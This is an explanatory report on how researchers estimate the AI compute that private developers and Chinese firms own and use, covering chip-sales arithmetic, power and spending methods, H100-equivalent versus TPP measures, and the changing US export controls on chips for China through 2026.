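# Measuring AI Compute at Private Firms and Under Export Controls

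## What is counted and which export rules apply

AI compute is the computing hardware that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The amount a developer has affects how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve, and largely for that reason the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022. Nobody keeps a public register of these chips. Listed chip vendors and cloud companies publish accounts, and some developers have released a figure for electric power or spending, but buyers of smuggled chips have strong reasons not to disclose their purchases. The available numbers are therefore mostly estimates that outside researchers make from sales records, power and spending figures, satellite images, factory output, court papers and the work the chips appear to have done.

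OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a fairly typical case. It was still a private company in August 2026, when its finance chief told staff to expect a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, as Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). It does not publish a chip count, but in 2025 it published the electrical capacity of the computing it used: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from these figures, using the method in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix that its main supplier, Nvidia, had sold a few months earlier, and divided the added power by what each type of chip draws in a working server. For 31 December 2025 this gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents (H100e),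 or the rated computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The top of that range is three-quarters higher than the bottom, even though this is one of the easier cases because OpenAI supplied the main input itself.

### From foundry to developer

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and the Chinese company Huawei (Ascend) design their own.

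Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes the processor, and a memory maker such as SK Hynix supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds the finished chips into racks. The buyer is usually a cloud company, either a hyperscaler (a very large one, such as Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud (a smaller one that specialises in renting out AI chips). The AI developer is last in this supply chain and often owns none of the hardware.

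The best public records come from the middle of the supply chain. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, split roughly by type of customer. In the quarter ending January 2026, hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia does not publish how many chips each of them bought, and because it often sells through server makers, its direct customer may not be the firm that runs the chips. Hyperscalers report their capital spending without separating out AI. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reports the revenue shares of its biggest customers but does not name them. Epoch AI infers that the customers behind 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 were Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia's annual report also says that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", a description OpenAI uses for itself, generated a meaningful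 amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers.

What developers disclose depends a good deal on whether they sell shares to the public. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX stated in its prospectus that its two Colossus sites near Memphis together provide about 1.0 GW of computing power. Previously, outsiders had to work out such figures.

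Even good sales accounts don't show when chips start running. Nvidia and the other vendors record a sale when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are in use. CoreWeave once put its installation time at about three months and had cut it to weeks by late 2025. Because sales have grown so fast, this deployment lag greatly affects estimates of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Epoch acknowledges that detailed evidence on the lag is lacking.

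### Owned, used and accessible compute

A firm's owned compute is the chips it holds. Its used compute is the chips it runs for its own work, and its accessible compute is every chip it can reach by any route, including rental. For example, by Epoch AI's median figures, Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 1.72 million were running. It also rented perhaps 91,000 H100e from cloud companies, though Epoch's range for rented compute starts at zero. Its used compute was therefore roughly 1.8 million H100e, and its accessible compute was roughly 2.4 million.

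For questions about AI capability, the number that matters is probably the compute used by a company's AI laboratory. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's most advanced models, had about 996,000 H100e (90% interval 606,000 to 1.64 million). Most of Meta's remaining compute ran the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch describes its estimate of the split as "pretty rough". The gap between the company's total and its laboratory's share is wider at Google, which owned about 4.98 million H100e while its laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million). Around half of Google's AI computing went to its cloud business.

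OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company, so adding a table of owners to a table of users counts many chips twice. Chips can also change users while keeping the same owner. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Those chips moved from SpaceXAI's used compute to Anthropic's, while SpaceX still owned them. Epoch counts chips as "used" if they are available for use, and does not try to estimate how often they sit idle.

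Estimates of China's compute can depend heavily on whether they count only the chips that Chinese companies own or all the chips they can use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely. Epoch's ownership figures for China exclude such chips because a foreign cloud company owns them. Chinese developers could therefore have access to much more compute than those figures show.

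### Two ways to weigh a chip

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean anything, so estimators convert them to a common unit. The usual one is the H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. "8-bit" means that each number is eight binary digits long. The peak is the "dense" speed, which excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the figure in Nvidia's brochures. On this scale, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100e, and one million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million.

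US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest product of speed and bit length counts. The official text gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, which is equivalent because one multiply-and-accumulate step (the "Mac") is two operations. On most chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed and leaves the product unchanged. Nvidia's B300 is an exception because it processes 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones. The figures below are for the B300 as Nvidia sells it in its GB300 racks.

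| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | about 5,000 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | none | about 15,000 |
| H100e by 8-bit speed | 1 | 5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.5 |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 |
| H100e by TPP | 1 | 60,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 3.8 |

Epoch, which compares chips by 8-bit speed, counts a block of 110,000 GB300 chips at Colossus 2 as 278,000 H100e. By TPP, the same block would come to about 417,000. The extra 139,000 are relevant only to work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, and outsiders rarely know how much of a developer's work does. Published estimates use both methods, so when a fleet consists largely of B300s, one H100e total can be 50% higher than another even if both assume the same number of chips. For a fleet of H100s, the two methods give the same total.

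Both measures are based on rated arithmetic performance. They leave out memory, the links between chips and software quality. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has slow arithmetic but fast memory, so it can be more useful than its H100e figure suggests.

### How an estimate gets its range

Most of the estimates come from a Monte Carlo calculation. For example, an analyst could estimate how many smuggled AI chips dealers in China sold in 2024 by multiplying two uncertain inputs, the number of dealers and the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% range of 38 to 150 dealers and a 95% range of 204 to 12,000 chips sold per dealer per year. Both ranges follow earlier work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

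A computer picks a random value from each range, with middle values more likely than extreme ones, and multiplies the two, repeating this many thousands of times. If both inputs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median product is about 118,000 chips. The 90% interval runs from about 19,000 to about 750,000, with 5% of products below it and 5% above. This is much narrower than the range of 8,000 to 1.8 million found by multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends, because a random draw rarely hits both extremes together. Grunewald and Fist's result was about 140,000 chips, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

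Better evidence on how much each dealer sells would help most, because nearly all of the uncertainty lies there. An exact count of the dealers would narrow the interval only to about 21,000 to 650,000.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals depend on its assumptions. For OpenAI, it put a 90% probability on the published gigawatts being IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment alone draws. If they include cooling and other overheads instead, the estimate for the end of 2025 drops to just over 1 million H100e, which is below the bottom of the published interval. Epoch has reasons for choosing that probability, but it is still a judgement. Epoch also warns that the intervals for two owners of Nvidia chips may overlap even when one clearly has more, because part of the uncertainty concerns Nvidia's total sales and would move both figures in the same direction.

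### US controls on chips for China

To send an advanced AI chip to China, an exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. BIS long reviewed these applications under a "presumption of denial", which comes close to a ban. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS released its first controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022. The 2023 text tightened them.

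The main loosening of the rules concerned the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives 8 December 2025 as the date President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies at 15,832 TPP, while the B300 has almost three times the TPP limit.

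Two later steps concern Chinese companies outside China. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, covers May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on chips these companies buy abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers chips they rent.

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the first controls on advanced AI chips for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
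| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes tighter and broader controls | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence for the H20 | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Commerce reverses its H20 restriction | Epoch AI |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review begins for the H200 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
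| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that firms with headquarters in China need licensed chips wherever they operate | Greenberg Traurig |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirement begins for chips bound for foreign data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |

US permission to sell a chip does not guarantee its delivery. The July 2025 reversal made the H20 legal to sell to China again under US rules, but China then restricted imports, so the chip did not arrive in the old quantities. A rule can also remain in place without being enforced. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

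The H200 rule also requires an applicant to report to BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States, a figure outsiders lack. The applicant's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half that number, so anyone who knew it could calculate an upper limit on legal shipments there. The rule does not require the applicant to publish the figure.

Until November 2026 the controls treated buying and renting differently. A Chinese company needed a licence to acquire advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could generally rent the same chips there from a foreign owner. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new threshold as 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s.

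## Chipmakers' sales records

Most estimates of how much AI compute exists start by dividing chipmakers' published revenue by chip price to get a number of chips. Company accounts rarely include prices or the mix of models sold, so analysts have to estimate both. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, contains such estimates for the largest chip designers. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

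### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the "compute" part of the company's data-centre revenue, which excludes networking equipment such as cables and switches. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, compute made up $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion in data-centre revenue. Epoch treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware and the rest as software and cloud services. It then splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia told investors. For the quarter to April 2025, for example, Nvidia put its Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) at nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue. Finally, Epoch divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

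The price is probably the weakest input. Nvidia publishes no price list, and press reports disagree, partly because some give the price of a bare chip and others a share of the price of a whole server. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than the chips alone. Epoch AI therefore uses ranges, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, and runs a Monte Carlo calculation over them.

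The H20 is a simpler case, because Nvidia designed it for China and reports of its price agree fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that it brought in about 13% of compute revenue while it was on sale, from February 2024 to April 2025. The calculation has two parts:

- Year to January 2025: 13% of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion. At $12,200 each, that is 1.09 million chips.
- Quarter to April 2025: $4.6 billion at $11,400 each is 0.40 million chips.

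H20 sales of about $18 billion across 2024 and 2025, at roughly $12,000 per chip, imply 1.5 million chips. Epoch's price ranges are $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, so the total could be anywhere from 1.24 million to 1.79 million. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes 1.5 million H20s worth about 224,000 H100 equivalents. Analysts cited by Reuters separately estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, which is consistent with the 2024 part of this estimate.

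The larger totals can also be checked against figures from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Epoch AI's change log, the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly after fixing a coding error and finding that the corrected Hopper count was higher than Nvidia's. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is therefore probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. Epoch's possible explanations for it include Blackwell prices that are too high and a wrong split of revenue between the two generations.

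Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another way to check the estimated chip counts, which is to calculate how much memory, packaging and silicon the chips would have needed and compare those amounts with other estimates of what the industry could supply.

### Chips without a market price

Through 2025, Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them, so there were no sales to count. But Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, and this spending is part of Broadcom's published revenue. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of its AI chip revenue. That gives $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion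 for Google. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is about $12 billion.

To get a price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the estimated costs of the silicon, the HBM, the packaging and the assembly, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. For the TPUv7, the newest version in the model, production costs of $4,600 to $5,500 imply a median price of about $12,000. Outside estimates for the same chip include $8,000 and $13,000.

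Estimates of total TPU computing power depend on the mix of versions as well as the number of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly production moves from one version to the next. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5%, but its estimate of their combined computing power rose by 36%, because the new mix had a larger share of faster versions. Google discloses little about the mix, and Epoch relies heavily on conversations with industry experts to estimate it.

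Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to count from sales records, because Amazon owns the firm that designs them and the outside companies that help with the design earn much less from them than Broadcom does from TPUs. Epoch AI first estimated that two data-centre campuses built for Anthropic held about 1 million Trainium2 chips, then scaled this up using rough guesses about the campuses' share of all Trainium2 chips. The result, published in early January 2026, was 2.5 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch adopted that number in place of its own, which was about 1.8 times as high.

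Even Amazon's figure is ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or already running. Epoch suggests an error of perhaps 10%. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal a little over 900,000 H100e.

### From sales to owners

Sales totals do not show who has the chips, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to allocate Nvidia's sales among major buyers. Roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, and Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For example, analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, which is about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

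The next step is to compare these shares with what the companies spent. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That seemed unlikely when AI was driving the spending up, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also allows for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

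(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, hyperscalers get about 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

Among the other owners, SpaceXAI's figure comes from the capacity of its Memphis sites, and CoreWeave's from its published chip counts and electrical capacity. The figure for Chinese companies counts the chips that Nvidia made for their market. The remaining compute, about a quarter of Nvidia's total, is classed as "Other". Smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, is also outside the main categories. "Other" probably includes many chips that were later smuggled to China, since Epoch AI finds that most of these seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

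Epoch's latest complete figures are for the end of 2025, when cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100e. Chipmakers sold more than half of that in 2025. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the final quarter, Google 976,000 and Huawei 132,000.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | about 14 million | 71% |
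| – of which Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| – of which Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
| Chinese companies | 1.16 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | about 550,000 | 3% |
| Other, by subtraction | about 3 million | 16% |

Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' share had risen from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs alone at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. CoreWeave's 90% interval is much narrower, from 811,000 to 866,000, because the company discloses so much. chipbriefing's *Weekly* gives the Chinese figure, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024. The figure includes Huawei's chips but excludes smuggled and rented ones. Chinese companies owned nearly five times as much compute as two years earlier, but Epoch AI reports that their share of the world total fell.

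These are shares of ownership, and they are a poor guide to where the chips are. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, and many of them were probably server makers. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe, as Epoch AI notes. Locating those chips by billing address would put most of them in the wrong part of the world. Nvidia's estimate relies on purchase orders and similar records, so it may be wrong if a buyer lied about the destination.

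Because of the deployment lag, several million of the 20 million H100e sold were not yet running at the end of 2025. But the total excludes chips that Nvidia had made and not yet sold. Its inventory was worth $21 billion at the time.

### Legal sales to China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, lists the foreign chips that China bought legally. Its figures, rounded here, come largely from Epoch AI's data, so they are not an independent check on Epoch's model.

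| Chip | Main period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | after October 2023 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
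| Total | | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

The 90% range for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but slightly less than half of the computing power. Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the 2022 rules. When the United States restricted those chips too, Nvidia designed the H20.

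Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100. Nvidia sold it worldwide, so estimators have to guess what fraction went to China. Epoch AI assumes 10% to 20%. The later chips were made for China, so they don't require this guess. The MI308X figure is AMD's disclosed 2025 China sales of $390 million divided by an assumed price of $12,000.

Neither Epoch nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have failed or been retired. This probably makes little difference to the world total, because so many of the chips are new. It could matter more for China's legal purchases. In the table, about 47% of the computing power from those purchases came from chips sold before the end of October 2023. Epoch estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years, so some of the A100s may already be out of service.

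### The 2026 forecast and the H200

The table stops before the H200, which the United States began licensing case by case in January 2026. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the smuggling estimate described earlier, expected legal imports, mainly H200s, to supply about 60% of China's new compute in 2026. His forecast now looks much too high.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a US limit of 100,000 chips per company in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). If that limit applied to all ten, they could have bought up to 1 million H200s, equal to 1 million H100e, which is more than twice the total in the table above.

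Actual sales were far smaller. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue.

Nvidia has not said how many chips this was, but the method used for the H20 gives a rough estimate. Epoch AI puts the price of the H100 and H200 at $26,000 for 2025. At that price, the October quarter's sales come to about 92,000 chips and the July quarter's to at most 34,000, so the total is no more than about 126,000. At $22,000, the bottom of Epoch's range, the total could be as high as 150,000. The total would be lower if Nvidia raised its prices to cover the 25% US tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

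Press reports suggest a similar number. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If all ten approved buyers had done so, the total would be about 100,000.

The size of the shortfall from 60% depends on how much compute China added from other sources. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). If Huawei only matched that in 2026, and China gained nothing from other Chinese chipmakers or from smuggling, legal imports of 126,000 H100e would be about 19% of the new compute. The other sources certainly added something, so the true share is probably lower. AMD also had Chinese orders pending in April 2026, and any deliveries would raise the share a little.

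The main obstacle was Beijing, which restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In early November about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If Beijing had let them all in, legal imports would have reached about 58% on the same assumptions about Huawei. The forecast was therefore reasonable about how many chips the United States would allow, but it did not account for how few China would accept.

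Those 600,000 chips also show a weakness in counting from revenue. At $26,000 each, they would be worth $15.6 billion, almost five times the most Nvidia can have earned from H200s in China over the two quarters. Nvidia may still have owned most of them or recorded them as sales to intermediaries elsewhere, or the reported number may be wrong. Nvidia's published revenue is not detailed enough to show which explanation is correct.

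Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said on 17 November that there were no current plans for more, and did not explain why. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast alone is weak evidence, because Nvidia made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion in China. Kress's statement is stronger evidence that legal imports will add little more in 2026, unless Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong before the end of the year.

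## Power, spending and leaked figures for US developers

Sales records help show who owns AI chips, but not how many each developer uses. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the chips five US developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). It based them on electric power, spending and, for laboratories inside larger companies, a guess about how the parent divides its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most compute at the end of 2025.

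| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI published |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Power estimate in an OpenAI memo |
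| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 | Chip counts at two sites |

### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI uses OpenAI's published power capacity to estimate which chips the company was running. Epoch first adjusts the 1,900 megawatts (MW) that OpenAI gave for the end of 2025. That figure could be off by up to 50 MW in either direction because of rounding. Epoch also assumes that the true value could be 0.9 to 1.2 times the published one, and it gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant gross power, which includes cooling, rather than IT power. After these adjustments, the median is 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

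Epoch next calculates the power each chip needs by dividing a typical server's power draw by the number of chips inside, then adding a median of 14% for other IT equipment. The GB200 here is a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's rack system.

| Chip | Server power per chip | With 14% added | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 0.32 | about 340 |
| H100 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | 1 | about 690 |
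| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210 |

If OpenAI had filled all 1,950 MW with H100s, it would have had about 1.3 million H100e, compared with about 2.4 million if it had used only GB200s. OpenAI hasn't published its actual mix of chips, so Epoch uses Nvidia's sales mix, excluding the models made for China. Epoch also assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips, because cloud contracts for AI chips typically last about five years. OpenAI had signed deals for AMD and Amazon chips, but Epoch assumes that none of these reached a significant scale in 2025.

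The deployment lag affects the estimate by changing this mix of chips. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means more of the capacity OpenAI added in 2025 consisted of older Hopper chips. Epoch assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. Varying the lag alone across this range moves the estimate between about 17% below the median and 16% above it. The final median of 1.74 million H100e is equivalent to roughly 890 H100e per megawatt.

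Newer chips also explain why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use. Its capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch's estimate of its compute roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. That starting estimate is uncertain because OpenAI reported its power capacity at the time as 0.2 GW, and rounding alone could cause an error of 25%. Epoch measured the bars in OpenAI's published chart to get a more exact number, but their heights matched the rounded labels.

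The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure refers to IT power or to gross power, which includes cooling. Epoch thinks it is IT power, mainly because technology companies usually quote IT power and because the gross-power reading gives a surprisingly low chip count of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is a little circular, because it uses an expectation about the answer to choose an input. The low count also depends on how much power the cooling takes. Epoch considers ratios of gross power to IT power from 1.1 to 1.7, and only the top of that range gives a count near 1 million. At 1.1, the estimate would be almost 1.6 million.

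### OpenAI's cloud bill

A separate estimate is based on OpenAI's spending on cloud compute, which press reports put at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the fleet was growing quickly, each year's total understates the year-end rate of spending. If spending grew smoothly through both years, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides a year-end rate of this kind by the rental price of a chip and gets 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. That implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, or one hour's use of the equivalent of one H100.

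This result is only 6% below the estimate from power, and the two methods are vulnerable to different errors, such as a mistake about cooling in the power method or a wrong rental price in the spending method. But the agreement is partly luck, because for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. The spending estimate also can't settle whether the capacity figure refers to IT power or gross power, since its interval includes most of the results that gross power would give. Epoch prefers the power method because OpenAI published its year-end capacity, while annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

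### A rival's figure for Anthropic

Epoch AI had no comparable disclosure for Anthropic. It relies mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look short of compute, and it was estimating another company's contracts from outside. Epoch therefore uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The low end also covers most of the risk that the memo's figure was for gross power.

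龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* cites a count by the news site The Information in which Anthropic had secured 1 to 2 GW before October 2025. That fits the memo, but it is a weak outside check because a developer can secure capacity long before any chips run there.

Anthropic's mix of chips is different from OpenAI's. It uses Amazon's Trainium2, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch estimates that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of Anthropic's power, with a range from 35% to 70%, and that it yields 754 H100e per megawatt. For the other chips Epoch uses 977, because TPUs and OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips appear to be about equally efficient. The blend comes to 865, and the calculation is then short:

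1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Raising the guessed share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the memo. A total above 1 million is consistent with a physical check, Epoch's estimate for Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic.

No one had published a power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch relied on spending, which The Information reported as $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Smooth growth between those totals would put the rate of spending at the turn of the year at about $4 billion. Epoch thinks growth was probably faster later in 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion. For the price it uses $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year rentals of an H100 had fallen to slightly over $2 during 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed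 longer contracts and used cheaper chips. There are 8,760 hours in a year:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. The formula assumes that Anthropic pays for every chip around the clock, whether or not the chip is in use, which is reasonable for long contracts.

The reported spending is hard to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but, by OpenAI's account, had about 75% as much power at the end of the year. Epoch lists several possible reasons. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so its annual spending reflected little of it. Its Trainium and TPU chips may be cheaper to rent. Its chips may also do less work per watt, in which case comparing power overstates Anthropic's computing capacity relative to OpenAI's. Or the two figures may follow different accounting rules.

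### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic has since published accounts that help choose between these explanations. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

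Over all of 2025, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives that revenue as $4.6 billion, so the cost was about $7.4 billion. The $6.8 billion reported in the press was therefore about 8% too low, though it may have covered a slightly narrower set of costs. Epoch's model had given a range of $5.7 billion to $8.2 billion.

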